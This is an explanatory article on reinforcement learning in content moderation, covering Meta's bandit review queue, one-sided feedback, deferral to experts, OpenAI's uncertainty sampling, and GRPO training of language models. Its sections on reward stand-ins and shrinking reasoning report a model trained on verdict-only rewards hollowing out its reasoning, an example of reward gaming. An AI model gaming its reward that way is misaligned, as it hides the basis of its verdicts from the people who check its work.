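# Reinforcement learning from human and environmental feedback in automated content moderation

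## What makes a moderation feedback loop reinforcement learning?

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, shows to fewer people or removes. Each platform has written content rules and pays moderators to decide whether posts break them. There are too many posts for moderators to read them all. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 moderators in spring 2023. Automated systems called detectors therefore score or classify content first. A detector can be anything from a list of banned phrases to a large language model.

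Facebook staff at first reviewed posts after users reported them, according to the company's *How We Review Content* (2020). By 2020, its detectors were finding many kinds of violation without a report. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Facebook's parent company, Meta, now plans to cut back on outside moderators and rely more on AI.

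Detectors need correcting because posts and rules change. The corrections come from responses to a detector's decisions, such as a moderator overruling it, a user complaining, or an author appealing. When those responses change how the system treats later posts, the platform has a feedback loop. One way to run such a loop is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to raise that score. Engineers use the term for several quite different arrangements, and evidence that one of them works is weak evidence that the others do.

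### One comment through the loop

In 2021, after the final of the European football championship, users directed racist comments at Black players, using emojis that were harmless in other settings. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes the Meta system that had to handle these comments.

Meta first runs many risk models, each of which scores the comment for a particular kind of violation. For this wave, engineers quickly added a hand-built model that looked for the emojis together with talk of football. Scores from different models are not on the same scale, so the system multiplies each one by a correction factor that reflects how well that model's past scores matched what moderators found. It then uses the highest result as its forecast of how severe the violation is.

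The system then removes clear violations automatically and sends the other flagged posts to moderators, starting with those that have a high forecast and a fast-growing audience. If the comment reaches a moderator, she rates its severity as zero if it breaks no rule and as a positive number if it does. If it breaks a rule, it is then removed.

Her verdict changes what happens to the next comment. Leaving aside an allowance for uncertainty and a discount for old data, the correction factor for a risk model is

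factor = Σ(score × severity) ÷ Σ(score²),

with both sums running over posts that moderators have reviewed. Suppose the emoji model gave two comments a score of 0.5 each, and moderators assigned them severities of 4 and 0. The factor is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, so a third comment with the same score gets a forecast of 2. If the moderator finds that one severe too, at 4, the factor rises to 4 ÷ 0.75, or about 5.3, and the fourth comment enters the queue with a forecast of about 2.7. (The severities are illustrative; the formula is Meta's.) Meta refreshes the factors every five minutes, so the queue can respond to a new form of abuse on the same evening.

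When moderators give a verdict, they mark which content rules the post broke, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes these labels as training material for the detectors that search for violations. One decision in the review tool therefore feeds two loops. The first reweights the existing risk models within minutes, and the second eventually retrains them. The terms defined next explain why only the reweighting is reinforcement learning.

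### State, action, reward and decision policy

*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard reinforcement learning vocabulary to another Meta system, which acts against abusive accounts. The *environment* is the platform and its users. The *state* is the information the system has on record when it must act, such as detector scores, the age of the account and earlier penalties. An *action* is one item from a fixed menu, which can include more than "remove" and "leave up". Wilson and colleagues list warnings, reduced visibility, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots), deletion, temporary bans and permanent loss of the account. The *reward* is the number the system is trained to increase. The *decision policy* is the learned mapping from state to action. The technical literature calls this the "policy", but in content moderation that word usually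 means the content rules.

For the football comment, the state is its list of risk scores, and the action is either sending it to a moderator or not. Avadhanula and colleagues measure success by "integrity value", which is (predicted future views + a constant) × severity. The constant keeps a severe violation with few predicted views from ending up at the bottom of the queue.

Both Meta systems are contextual bandits, a form of reinforcement learning that picks one action per case and receives the result of that action only. In general reinforcement learning, the value of an action also depends on the situation it leads to. Wilson and colleagues write the general reward as r(x, a, x′), where x is the state, a the action and x′ the state afterwards, and their own as r(x, a). A general system could plan a series of steps, such as issuing a warning now to make a later penalty more effective.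 A bandit's reward for the warning would count only improvement within a set period after it.

A moderation system gets feedback only on the action it takes. If it leaves the football comment alone, no moderator assigns a severity and the correction factors do not change, so the data do not distinguish a wrong decision to skip a post from a right one. Bandit systems address this through exploration, which means choosing some actions for the information they will provide rather than for their expected immediate value.

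These terms apply to AI chat services as well as social networks. Chat services run safety classifiers, often called guard models, which judge both the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply; *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tests such models on both tasks. The service allows or blocks the text, and its operator then relies on complaints, later misuse or a reviewer to find out whether that decision was right. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe social networks and chat providers as facing similar challenges.

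### Precision and recall

Two ratios describe how good a detector is: *precision*, the share of flagged items that are violations, and *recall*, the share of violations that are flagged. If 50 of 1,000 comments break the rules and a detector flags 40 comments, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

Engineers can usually raise recall and lower precision, or the reverse, by changing the score at which the detector flags a comment. With a lower threshold, the same detector might flag 100 comments and catch 45 of the 50 violations. Recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 45%, with 55 comments wrongly flagged instead of 10. Accuracy is little help because violations are rare. A detector that never flags anything is right about 950 of these 1,000 comments but has a recall of zero.

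At platform scale, false positives and missed violations are both large problems. Meta's *how enforcement technology works* (2022) warns that an overly aggressive detector will remove millions of innocent posts, while one that is too cautious can miss a known piece of misinformation because it appears in a screenshot that includes the computer's menu bar. Missed violations are also harder to count than false positives. Moderators measure precision by checking a sample of what the system has acted on; Meta may have two people label the same item, with a third to break ties. To measure recall, they also need to find violations the detector missed, which requires looking through unflagged posts.

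Wilson and colleagues argue that better classification is the wrong goal. A detector produces a score, and the platform must still decide how to act on it. If the platform can only block or allow, all it can adjust is the threshold. A CAPTCHA takes an honest user a few seconds and may stop a bot, so adding that option lets the platform act on many doubtful cases it would otherwise have had to ignore. I think this describes the problem correctly, but the difficulty then becomes deciding how much each kind of harm should count.

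### Four ways to update a detector

Feedback alone does not make a loop reinforcement learning, since a system can respond to feedback without learning from it, as a thermostat does. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a moderator that works in a similar way. At each step, it compares the platform's condition with desired values, predicts the effects of the available interventions, applies the best combination and then measures the platform's condition again. The predictions may come from earlier studies, so the loop can run without any learning.

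Moderation systems that learn can be classified by whether they are trained to increase the reward from actions they chose themselves, and by whether those actions take effect on a live platform.

Moderation systems usually rely on periodic supervised retraining. Engineers collect posts with moderators' verdicts, train a detector to reproduce those verdicts, deploy it, and repeat the process when it becomes outdated. Each training example includes the verdict the detector should predict, and training reduces the difference between the prediction and that verdict. Training doesn't reward actions, so this is not reinforcement learning, even though the deployed detector influences which posts moderators label for the next round. Meta's previous ranking system worked this way, and Avadhanula and colleagues criticize it for not exploring new kinds of violation enough to keep up with them.

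With a contextual bandit updated live, the answer to both questions is yes. The system sends a post to review, a moderator returns a verdict, and the system uses that verdict to adjust its next decision. It makes some choices mainly to gather information. The phrase "reinforcement learning from moderation feedback" most naturally suggests this arrangement, which doesn't require a sophisticated model. In the Meta queue, the part that learns live is a set of multipliers.

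Liu and colleagues, at Meta, use the term "reinforcement learning" for something quite different. They train a language model on posts that experts have already labeled. The model reads the rules and a post, then writes several separate answers, each with some reasoning and a verdict. In the simplest version, a program rewards each answer whose verdict matches the stored label. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The algorithm is reinforcement learning, but its "environment" is a file of stored labels, and training involves no post removals or user reactions.

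Training on a file of labeled examples avoids the main limitation of a bandit, which sees the reward only for the action it chose. Each example already has a label, and with only two possible verdicts, that label determines the reward for both. But labeling is slow. Liu and colleagues report that trained experts produce a few hundred labels a week, and that each round of correction adds several weeks. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) uses the same algorithm on hateful and propagandistic memes and describes it as operating online. Here "online" means that the model writes new answers during training, not that new feedback arrives from a platform.

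The remaining arrangement is preference training on the deployed model's mistakes. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it in *VLM as Policy* for daily updates of KuaiMod, the detector of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. They collect cases where the model's decision conflicts with users' reactions, and moderators decide which was right. Where the model was wrong, its answer is paired with a corrected one, and training makes the corrected answer more probable relative to the wrong one. Lu and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from user feedback and name a falling report rate as the reward, but the report rate does not appear in the training formula. Reports help select the cases and moderators supply the right answers, so the method is closer to supervised correction than to a bandit.

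### Where the feedback comes from

Each arrangement is only as good as its feedback signal, and platforms have several kinds of signal. The last column of this table gives the error each signal seems most prone to, based on how the signal arises and not on measured error rates.

| Signal | What it measures | Who supplies it | Delay | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator verdicts | Whether a post breaks the content rules, and how badly | Moderators | The wait in the review queue | Misjudged borderline posts |
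| User reports | That somebody objects to a post | Viewers | Starts only once people have seen the post | Objections to posts that break no rule |
| Dislikes | Whether viewers enjoy a post | Viewers | Short, once the post has an audience | Distaste that passes for a violation |
| Appeals | Whether a removal or penalty was a mistake | The author, then a moderator | The author's response time plus a second review | Silence from authors with a good case |
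| Repeat abuse | Whether an account carries on after an action | Platform logs | The length of the observation period | Abuse in a form that the counting rules miss |
| Prevalence samples | The share of content views that are views of violating content | Moderators who label a random sample | The time to draw and label the sample | Chance variation when violations are rare |

Moderator verdicts come closest to telling a platform what it wants to know, and most of the systems above learn from them. Lykouris and Weng point out that the detector partly causes the delay in these verdicts, because sending more posts to review lengthens the queue and postpones the verdicts it is supposed to learn from.

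Reports, dislikes and votes are plentiful, but they record users' reactions, which can differ from moderators' judgments. Lu and colleagues found videos that upset some users but broke no rule, and they train KuaiMod to explain why such videos may stay. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025), a study of a tool that helps Reddit moderators find posts worth encouraging, notes that votes in aggregate can also favor engagement bait over what moderators value.

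Appeals can reveal only cases where a platform wrongly acted on content. Facebook (2019) counts the content that people appealed separately from the content that it later restored, and restorations are the better guide to mistakes. Neither count can reveal violations that the platform never acted on, because people appeal only after it has acted on their content.

Prevalence fills that gap. Facebook (2019) prefers it because a sample of views can include harmful posts that no detector or user has flagged. Meta says its measurement covers the surfaces that account for more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram but excludes private conversations. Because prevalence describes the platform as a whole, it can show that harmful posts received a larger share of views this quarter, but not which of several million decisions caused the increase. It is therefore more useful for checking a learning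 system than for rewarding individual actions.

### The reward as a stand-in

On a charitable reading, a platform wants to protect people from harm without silencing those who have done nothing wrong. Log files don't record whether it achieves this, so designers pick something they can count and hope that it correlates with success.

Wilson and colleagues show how much the choice matters with the example of an account that may be posting spam. In their simplest version the reward is

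−(change in spam posts + w × legitimate posts blocked),

where w is the number of spam posts that the platform would tolerate to avoid blocking one legitimate post. Put some illustrative numbers in. Disabling the account would prevent 10 spam posts and block 3 legitimate ones, for a reward of 10 − 3w. A CAPTCHA would prevent 6 and block 0.5 on average, for 6 − 0.5w. Doing nothing earns zero. With w below 1.6 the best action is to disable the account; between 1.6 and 12 it is the CAPTCHA; above 12 it is to do nothing. The evidence about the account is identical in all three cases. Only w differs, and w is a judgment about whose inconvenience counts for how much, which no quantity of feedback can supply.

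A reward can also omit outcomes that matter. Meta's *Training AI to detect hate speech in the real world* (2020), which introduced a system called the Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer, gives the example of a detector that catches hate speech hardly anyone sees but misses posts that spread widely. Its predictions may look good even though people are no safer. Tessa and colleagues had to add a separate penalty for disproportionate punishments, because punishing minor violations harshly can improve the platform-wide figures.

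Training on a stand-in for the real aim can go wrong in three ways. Biased feedback teaches the system to repeat people's mistakes, for instance when moderators misjudge one dialect more often than another. Drift, a change over time in the content, rules, moderators or detector, makes past training less applicable to current posts. Reward gaming increases the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, when Liu and colleagues rewarded their model only for a correct final label, its written reasoning shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, often with nothing of substance before the verdict.

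## How does a detector learn when moderators see only some posts?

Moderators' verdicts are subject to bias and drift, and they also cover very few posts. In December 2021, according to Avadhanula and colleagues, Meta's moderators reviewed over 2 million items a day. That is about one for every thousand posts, based on the 60 billion posts a month that Facebook later reported. The system that learns from these verdicts also helps choose which posts moderators review, so the violations it misses can go uncorrected indefinitely. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

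### Inside Meta's review queue

Meta at first gave each type of violation a fixed share of its moderators' time, so it could not respond when one type surged. It then moved to Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), the periodically retrained ranking model that the bandit later replaced. WPIE scored posts for all violation types together and did better overall, but it was less precise on particular violations than the specialized risk models. The bandit uses the specialized models again and continually updates how much to rely on each one.

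In the football example, each risk model had a single correction factor. The deployed system instead divides each model's scores into bins, roughly by quantile, and learns a separate factor for each bin, because a model's highest scores can be reliable while its middle scores are useless. It fits these factors only on each model's highest-scoring examples.

Whenever a moderator becomes free, the system chooses from all flagged posts that are still up. A post passed over at noon can therefore be chosen at two o'clock if moderators are less busy or more people are sharing it. The order depends on how fast each post's integrity value is changing. Suppose one post has a severity forecast of 2 and its predicted views are growing by 1,000 an hour, while another has a forecast of 4 and growth of 200 an hour. Multiplying growth by severity gives rates of 2,000 and 800, so the less severe post goes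 first. Avadhanula and colleagues adapted this rule from research on job scheduling.

### The bonus for uncertainty

A correction factor is only an estimate, and for a new risk model it is a poor one. The system therefore adds a bonus to the factor before multiplying:

forecast = the highest value, across risk models, of (factor + bonus) × score

bonus = noise × √(log(1/δ) ÷ Σ score²)

The sum runs over reviewed posts in the same score bin. "Noise" estimates how widely moderators' verdicts scatter around the forecasts. Engineers choose δ, a small number that limits the probability that the true factor exceeds factor + bonus. That total is an upper confidence bound, and the method is called UCB.

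The sum of squared scores measures how much evidence the system has about a risk model. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of this sum, so a new model with a hundredth of an older model's total gets a bonus ten times as large, if the noise is equal.

For example, an established model might have a factor of 3 and 1,600 reviewed posts, while a new model has a factor of 2 and 16 reviewed posts. If every post has a score of 0.5, the sums of squared scores are 400 and 4. If noise × √log(1/δ) is 4 for both models, the bonuses are 4 ÷ √400 = 0.2 and 4 ÷ √4 = 2. For a new post scored at 0.5, the established model's forecast is (3 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 1.6 and the new model's is (2 + 2) × 0.5 = 2.0. With equal audience growth, the new model's post therefore reaches a moderator sooner. Without the bonuses, the forecasts would be 1.5 and 1.0, and the established model's post would come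 first.

Each further review of such a post adds 0.25 to the new model's sum. After 48 more, the sum is 16 and the bonus has fallen to 1. If the verdicts have kept the factor at 2, the forecast is now 1.5, and these posts rank below the established model's posts. If moderators had found severe violations instead, the factor would have risen and the posts would have kept their place. Reviews can thus show whether a hastily built emoji detector is reliable, so nobody has to guess in advance.

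Because the bonus multiplies the score, a post that every risk model scores at zero gets a forecast of zero, however uncertain the factors are. Meta's exploration can show whether a risk model is any good, but it can't reveal a form of abuse that none of the models detects. Somebody has to notice that abuse by other means and build a model for it.

The main alternative to UCB is Thompson sampling, which uses randomness to explore. The system draws one hypothesis at random from those its data make plausible, takes the action that looks best under that hypothesis, and updates on the result (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*). Meta chose UCB because it did better in a simulator built on a rolling 30 days of past data. Moderators had judged only posts that the existing system sent them, so the simulator was probably a weak test of how well either method finds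 what that system missed.

### Letting old verdicts fade

Old verdicts mislead because users learn to evade detection and Meta revises its content rules. Meta therefore multiplies each verdict's weight by γ^h, where γ is a number below 1 and h is the content's age in hours:

factor = Σ(γ^h × score × severity) ÷ Σ(γ^h × score²)

The system drops a verdict once the content passes a cut-off age. If γ were 0.99, a verdict on day-old content would count 79% as much as a fresh one, and a verdict on week-old content 18% as much. A lower γ makes the queue react faster but bases each factor on less evidence.

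Both sums are running totals, so the system can update them as verdicts arrive without reprocessing the whole history. Avadhanula and colleagues say this cut the database queries from tens of thousands to one, which helps make five-minute updates practical.

Discounting also restarts exploration. If moderators stop seeing posts from one risk model, its two sums shrink at the same rate, so its factor doesn't change. But the bonus depends only on the lower sum. With γ at 0.99, that sum halves in 69 hours, and the bonus grows by about 40% if the noise estimate stays the same. So a model that lost its place in the queue can eventually get another trial. The drawback is that the system keeps using some reviews to check models that are already well understood.

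### The August 2021 test

Meta tested the bandit against WPIE from 9 to 20 August 2021, in markets ranging from Indonesian speakers to all of North America. Moderators reviewed 1,184,526 items under WPIE and 963,908 under the bandit. With reviewer capacity held fixed, the bandit produced 13% more integrity value (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%).

The interval excludes zero, so the bandit probably did better than WPIE. The size of the improvement is very uncertain, because gains of 2% and 24% both fit the data.

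Avadhanula and colleagues also estimate that WPIE would need about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the bandit. They give no interval for this estimate, and it would presumably be far smaller if the true gain were near 1%. At 2,000 hours a year each, about 390 full-time moderators could do that work, which is under 3% of the 15,000 Meta then had. It would be odd if 3% more labor produced 13% more value, because each extra review in a ranked queue should be worth less than the one before. The estimate may cover only part of Meta's review work.

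The bandit differed from WPIE in its specialized models, its frequent updates and its exploration, and Meta reports no third group that used the same queue with the exploration bonus switched off. The 13% is therefore not evidence that exploration helps. Exploration may even have lowered the result over the twelve days, since its drawbacks come before its benefits.

Meta also withdrew the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through the test because of world events. Dari and Pashto are the main languages of Afghanistan, where the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August. Content in those markets was probably changing faster than anywhere else in the test, so the published result leaves out the conditions the bandit was designed for.

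Meta adds up integrity value only over the posts it sends to review. A higher total means that moderators spent their time on posts that mattered more by Meta's measure, but the total does not include violations that neither system flagged.

### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call this kind of one-sided feedback "apple tasting". Just as a taster has to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good, a platform has to send a post to a moderator to find out whether it is harmful. In the standard setting, a learner accepts or rejects each item in a series and then receives the right answer. In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied a variant in which the learner receives the answer only when it accepts. They published a journal version, *Apple Tasting*, in 2000.

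A short calculation shows what the missing answers cost. Suppose that some rule separates violations from innocent posts perfectly, and that a learner with full feedback would make at most M mistakes before it settled on that rule. With one-sided feedback, the learner can still discover the violations it misses if it sends a fraction p of the seemingly harmless posts to review anyway. Over T posts, that takes at most about pT extra reviews. For every missed violation that these reviews catch, about 1/p occur, and the learner needs to catch at most M of them. Leaving aside the few innocent posts that it flags by mistake, the total cost is at most

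pT + M/p.

This is lowest when p = √(M/T), and it then equals 2√(MT).

With a million posts and M = 100, the best p is 1%, which means 10,000 extra reviews and up to 10,000 missed violations. Checking one post in 10,000 would take only 100 reviews, but the limit on missed violations would rise to a million, the total number of posts, so it would guarantee nothing. The best p also depends on how bad a miss is. If a missed violation does 25 times as much damage as a wasted review, the best p rises to 5%, which means 50,000 extra reviews and at most 2,000 missed violations.

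When a perfect rule exists and the learner has full feedback, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays within a fixed limit or grows in proportion to the number of posts, T. One-sided feedback adds an intermediate case, in which even the best learner's worst-case mistakes grow in proportion to √T. Four times as many posts bring twice as many mistakes, so mistakes per post fall while the total keeps rising. Real platforms face a harder problem, because moderators disagree about borderline posts and no rule sorts them perfectly.

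### When moderators have a backlog

In apple tasting, the learner gets feedback immediately. Moderators have a backlog, so each post a platform sends them delays the others. Lykouris and Weng model this with three decisions for the platform: whether a new post stays up for now, whether it joins the review queue, and which waiting post goes to the next free moderator. The detector receives only the post's type, and a moderator's review reveals how harmful the post is.

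They first show why two simple approaches fail. Suppose one post arrives in every period and the only moderator finishes a review in half of the periods. If the platform relies on the detector alone, the detector's errors remain uncorrected for as long as people view the posts. If it sends every post to review, the queue grows until posts have lost their audience by the time the moderator opens them. In both cases, the avoidable loss grows in proportion to a post's lifetime, which is how long people view it.

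Lykouris and Weng's own rule takes the queue into account. When they assume that the platform already knows how harmful each type tends to be, it admits a post if

β × r × ℓ ≥ the number of posts of that type already waiting.

Here r is the expected loss per period from relying on the detector, ℓ is the post's lifetime, and β is a constant that sets how long a queue the platform tolerates. One simulation includes text posts that are equally likely to be harmful or harmless. The detector is wrong about half of them whatever it predicts, so r is 0.5. With a lifetime of 10,000 periods and β at about 0.007, the platform admits texts to the queue until about 35 are waiting, and beyond that it accepts the detector's decision. In another simulation, staffing alternated between nine moderators for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000. The rule performed close to an idealized benchmark, while five policies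 that ignored the queue did much worse.

A real platform has to learn r from verdicts. Lykouris and Weng prove that plugging in an optimistic estimate, much as Meta does with severity, can fail completely. Their simulation adds videos, 95% of which are harmful, with a lifetime of 1,000 periods. No moderator has reviewed a video yet, so the system uses the highest r it allows, which is 1. It still stops admitting videos for review once about seven are waiting, because their lifetime is short, whereas it lets at least 35 texts build up. Moderators always work on the longer queue, so they review none of the roughly 38,000 videos that arrive over 100,000 periods. Without verdicts, the system's estimate of the videos' harm stays at zero and it leaves them all up.

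The optimistic rule fails because it counts only a review's effect on the post being reviewed, when a verdict on one video would also improve the decisions on thousands of later ones. Lykouris and Weng add a second queue for posts of any type that the system cannot yet confidently classify as harmful or harmless on average. Moderators review posts in this queue first, and it holds only one at a time so that it doesn't use up their capacity. By the paper's confidence formula, roughly a hundred verdicts would be enough to establish that the videos are harmful.

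It is less clear that Meta's queue would fail in the same way, although Lykouris and Weng describe it as a similar optimism-only method. The optimistic estimate in their model has a ceiling, whereas Meta's published bonus grows without limit as the evidence about a risk model shrinks. Posts from a nearly untested model should therefore reach a moderator eventually, though those with small audiences may wait a long time. Lykouris and Weng also assume that moderators never make mistakes and that each type of post stays equally harmful over time, and they acknowledge that Meta's method needs neither assumption. They prove that optimism alone can fail, but they don't show how often it fails on real platforms.

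A similar problem arises when a large language model makes the first decision. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends the query to an expert with a backlog. Each answer comes with a confidence level, such as the number of repeated attempts that agree. The system has to learn how accurate each level is, but it receives the correct answer only for queries it sends to the expert.

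If nine of the first ten answers at some level are correct and the system treats 90% as the true accuracy, it may stop consulting the expert about that level and never discover if the true accuracy is lower. Saketos and colleagues instead use the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the data. For a run of 50,000 queries, their formula puts this at about 16% after nine correct answers out of ten. If the expert is worth consulting whenever accuracy is below 80%, the system needs about 360 verdicts with a 90% success rate before it stops consulting the expert about that level. Like Meta's optimistic estimate of severity, this pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy sends doubtful cases to a person.

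The experiments used math and medical questions, so they are only indirect evidence about moderation. Taking the queue into account made no difference when the expert could finish each query before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping losses low once the expert fell behind.

### Sampling where the detector is unsure

A platform can also choose posts for labeling separately from enforcement, purely to improve the next version of the detector, as OpenAI did for its moderation service. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts would contain about four examples of self-harm and fewer than two hateful threats.

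OpenAI starts with a large random sample of real traffic, masks personal information and scores the sample with its current detector. It then picks some items for labeling at random, some from those that score above a threshold, and some by uncertainty sampling, which takes the items with scores closest to 0.5. Engineers combine the selections, weight them to increase variety, retrain the detector, and repeat. Markov and colleagues report that this method captured up to 22 times as many violating samples and improved performance on rare categories by up to ten times.

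This is supervised retraining, and it measures uncertainty differently from Meta's bandit. A score of 0.5 may mean that the detector has seen too few similar posts, in which case more labels will help. It may also mean that similar posts split evenly, like the texts in Lykouris and Weng's simulation, in which case another label adds almost nothing once the detector has seen many. Meta's bonus shrinks as verdicts accumulate, but a score can stay near 0.5 indefinitely, so similar posts can keep being selected for labeling.

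Uncertainty sampling also misses errors that the detector makes with confidence. Early versions of OpenAI's model classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Sampling posts that score above the threshold can catch such false positives. A violation that scores near zero can turn up only in the random selection, and at a rate of 0.017%, it takes nearly 6,000 random labels on average to find one hateful threat, whatever its score.

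Lykouris and Weng object to reserving part of the moderators' time for separate labeling, because a fixed reserve cannot adapt when the number of posts rises or falls. Their complaint about efficiency is fair, but random selection, unlike the more sophisticated methods here, still works when the detector's scores are wrong.

### What exploration costs

Exploration uses up moderators' time. In the worked example for Meta's queue, each post from the new risk model had an expected severity of 1.0, compared with 1.5 for the established model's posts. The 48 exploratory reviews therefore gave up 24 units of severity. If the new model's true factor were 6, its posts would have an expected severity of 3.0 each, 1.5 more than the established model's. Suppose one new model in ten turns out that well and the other nine stay at a factor of 2. The nine failures lose 216 units, and the successful model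 needs 144 posts to make up that loss. If the wave of abuse ends sooner, the platform would have done better not to explore.

Exploration also harms viewers, because other violations stay up while moderators review exploratory posts. If each review takes three minutes, 48 of them occupy a single moderator for 2.4 hours. A harmful post that gets 1,000 views an hour would gain another 2,400 views while waiting behind them. With 48 moderators on duty, the delay would be three minutes and the post would gain 50 views. Exploration therefore does viewers much more harm in a language with few moderators, where a detector is also likely to have the fewest verdicts to learn from.

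All these systems explore by sending posts to a person for a verdict, and none deliberately leaves up a post it has classified as harmful to learn from the outcome. This limits the danger to viewers, but it doesn't correct mistaken automatic removals. If a detector gives an innocent phrase a high harm score, the correction has to come from an appeal or from moderators who check a share of the removals. These checks expose no viewers to harm because the posts are already down, but the users who wrote them have to wait for a correction. If the phrase is common in one group's dialect, most of those users will belong to that group.

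## How does reinforcement learning train a language model to apply content rules?

Meta's review queue learns how much weight to give each risk model's scores, but not what a post means or what a rule requires, so moderators make that judgment. A large language model can take both the post and the rules as input, so a platform can try to train it to make the judgment instead. Liu and colleagues did this in December 2025 for three kinds of violation on Meta's products, using small models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

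Each training prompt contains an instruction, the content rules as numbered steps, and a post. It can also include details of the account, such as its follower count. The model writes its reasoning, then gives its verdict in a fixed format so that a program can compare it with an expert's label. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Researchers call such a reward verifiable because checking it takes no further judgment. In programming, a compiler can check much of the work as well as the result. Moderation has no "safety compiler", as Liu and colleagues put it, so the program checks only the verdict, not the steps leading to it.

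### Comparing answers to the same post

The training algorithm, which compares a group of answers to the same post, is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. GRPO converts their rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose six of eight answers match the expert's label. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about +0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about −1.73. An answer's advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, though a cap limits each update. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so training would raise its probability more strongly.

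If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the post has no effect on the model. This becomes a bigger problem as the model improves. A model that is right 95% of the time on a post will get all eight answers right about two times in three, but all 64 right only 4% of the time. On one of Meta's tasks, going from 8 answers per post to 64 raised the performance score from 0.17 to 0.65, though with 128 answers it was only 0.55. On another task, going from 8 to 64 answers raised the score only from 0.53 to 0.62.

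*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next word or part of a word, and the reward usually arrives only at the end. An answer of 250 words involves several hundred actions. GRPO applies the same advantage to all of them, so if the verdict is right, training reinforces the whole answer, including any bad reasoning.

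The standard algorithm also subtracts a penalty when the model moves away from the version that training started with. Liu and colleagues set this penalty to zero because their models performed better without it.

### A few hundred labels

At Meta, the people who write the content rules first label a few hundred posts to set the standard. Training expert reviewers then takes a couple of months, and expanding to a few thousand labels takes several more months and costs at least ten times as much. A method that needs only the first few hundred labels could therefore start much earlier.

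Liu and colleagues report that models trained with reinforcement learning on 661 posts for one task and 200 for another often matched or beat supervised models trained on tens of thousands. One reason may be that GRPO uses each label many times. With 64 answers per post, a single pass over 661 labeled posts produces more than 42,000 graded answers, so the method needs far more computation per label than supervised training does.

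The comparison may overstate the advantage of reinforcement learning. Its few hundred examples were of high quality, and Meta sampled them the same way as the ground-truth set. If the tens of thousands of supervised examples were less carefully labeled or less like the test posts, part of the advantage comes from the data rather than the algorithm.

Supervised training and reinforcement learning also work in sequence. After supervised training on a few thousand examples, a round of reinforcement learning raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points. (Recall at 90% precision is the share of all violations the detector catches when its threshold is set so that nine in ten flagged posts are violations.) The gain was smaller after supervised training on tens of thousands of examples. Liu and colleagues think that heavy supervised training makes the model less likely to try alternatives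 to the patterns it has already learned.

Reinforcement learning also seems to work mostly by making the model choose more reliably among answers it could already give. On one task, it raised the supervised model's single-attempt accuracy from 72% to 82%. But the supervised model was right in at least half of 32 attempts on 77% of posts, so a majority vote among those attempts would have achieved about half of the gain. If a model never reaches the right verdict on some kind of post, GRPO has no successful answer to reinforce.

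### The 61 posts that split the model

A post affects training only when the model's answers to it differ, so Liu and colleagues tried to find such posts before training. They had the model answer each of 677 labeled posts six times. They called a post easy if all six answers were right, hard if all six were wrong, and a disagreement if the answers were mixed.

They report 566 easy posts, 76 hard ones and 61 disagreements, which add up to 703, but they give the total as 677. They also give 601 as the total for easy posts and disagreements, though 566 and 61 add up to 627. Both reported totals are 26 too low and would be correct if there were 540 easy posts, so the most likely explanation is that only the count of easy posts is wrong.

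Training on all the posts gave an F1 of 0.87. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Training on the 61 disagreements alone gave 0.88, and training on the easy posts alone gave 0.79. The difference between 0.87 and 0.88 is well within the margin of error, so only 9% of the posts did as well as the whole set. Removing only the hard posts lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86, which doesn't support the paper's claim that removing hard posts consistently improves performance.

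Liu and colleagues had labels for every post before they selected the 61, so their experiment saved no labeling. The method could save labeling in practice, because checking whether a model gives conflicting answers about a post requires no labels. A platform could run the model on several hundred unlabeled posts and ask experts only about those that got conflicting answers.

That shortcut has the same weakness as OpenAI's uncertainty sampling. The model was wrong six times out of six on the 76 hard posts, so its answers agreed and the filter would skip those posts. Some of them may have had the wrong expert label. The model confidently misjudges the others, which include both violations and innocent posts. GRPO can do little with them because a group in which every answer is wrong produces no training signal.

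### When the reasoning shrinks

When the reward depended only on the verdict, performance soon stopped improving, and the model's reasoning shrank to fewer than 50 words. The reward did not depend on length, so it alone can't explain the shortening. One cause may be a bias in how GRPO's updates treat answers of different lengths, which Liu and colleagues tried to reduce by changing how they normalized the rewards. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model probably contributed too, since it would have discouraged such a large change.

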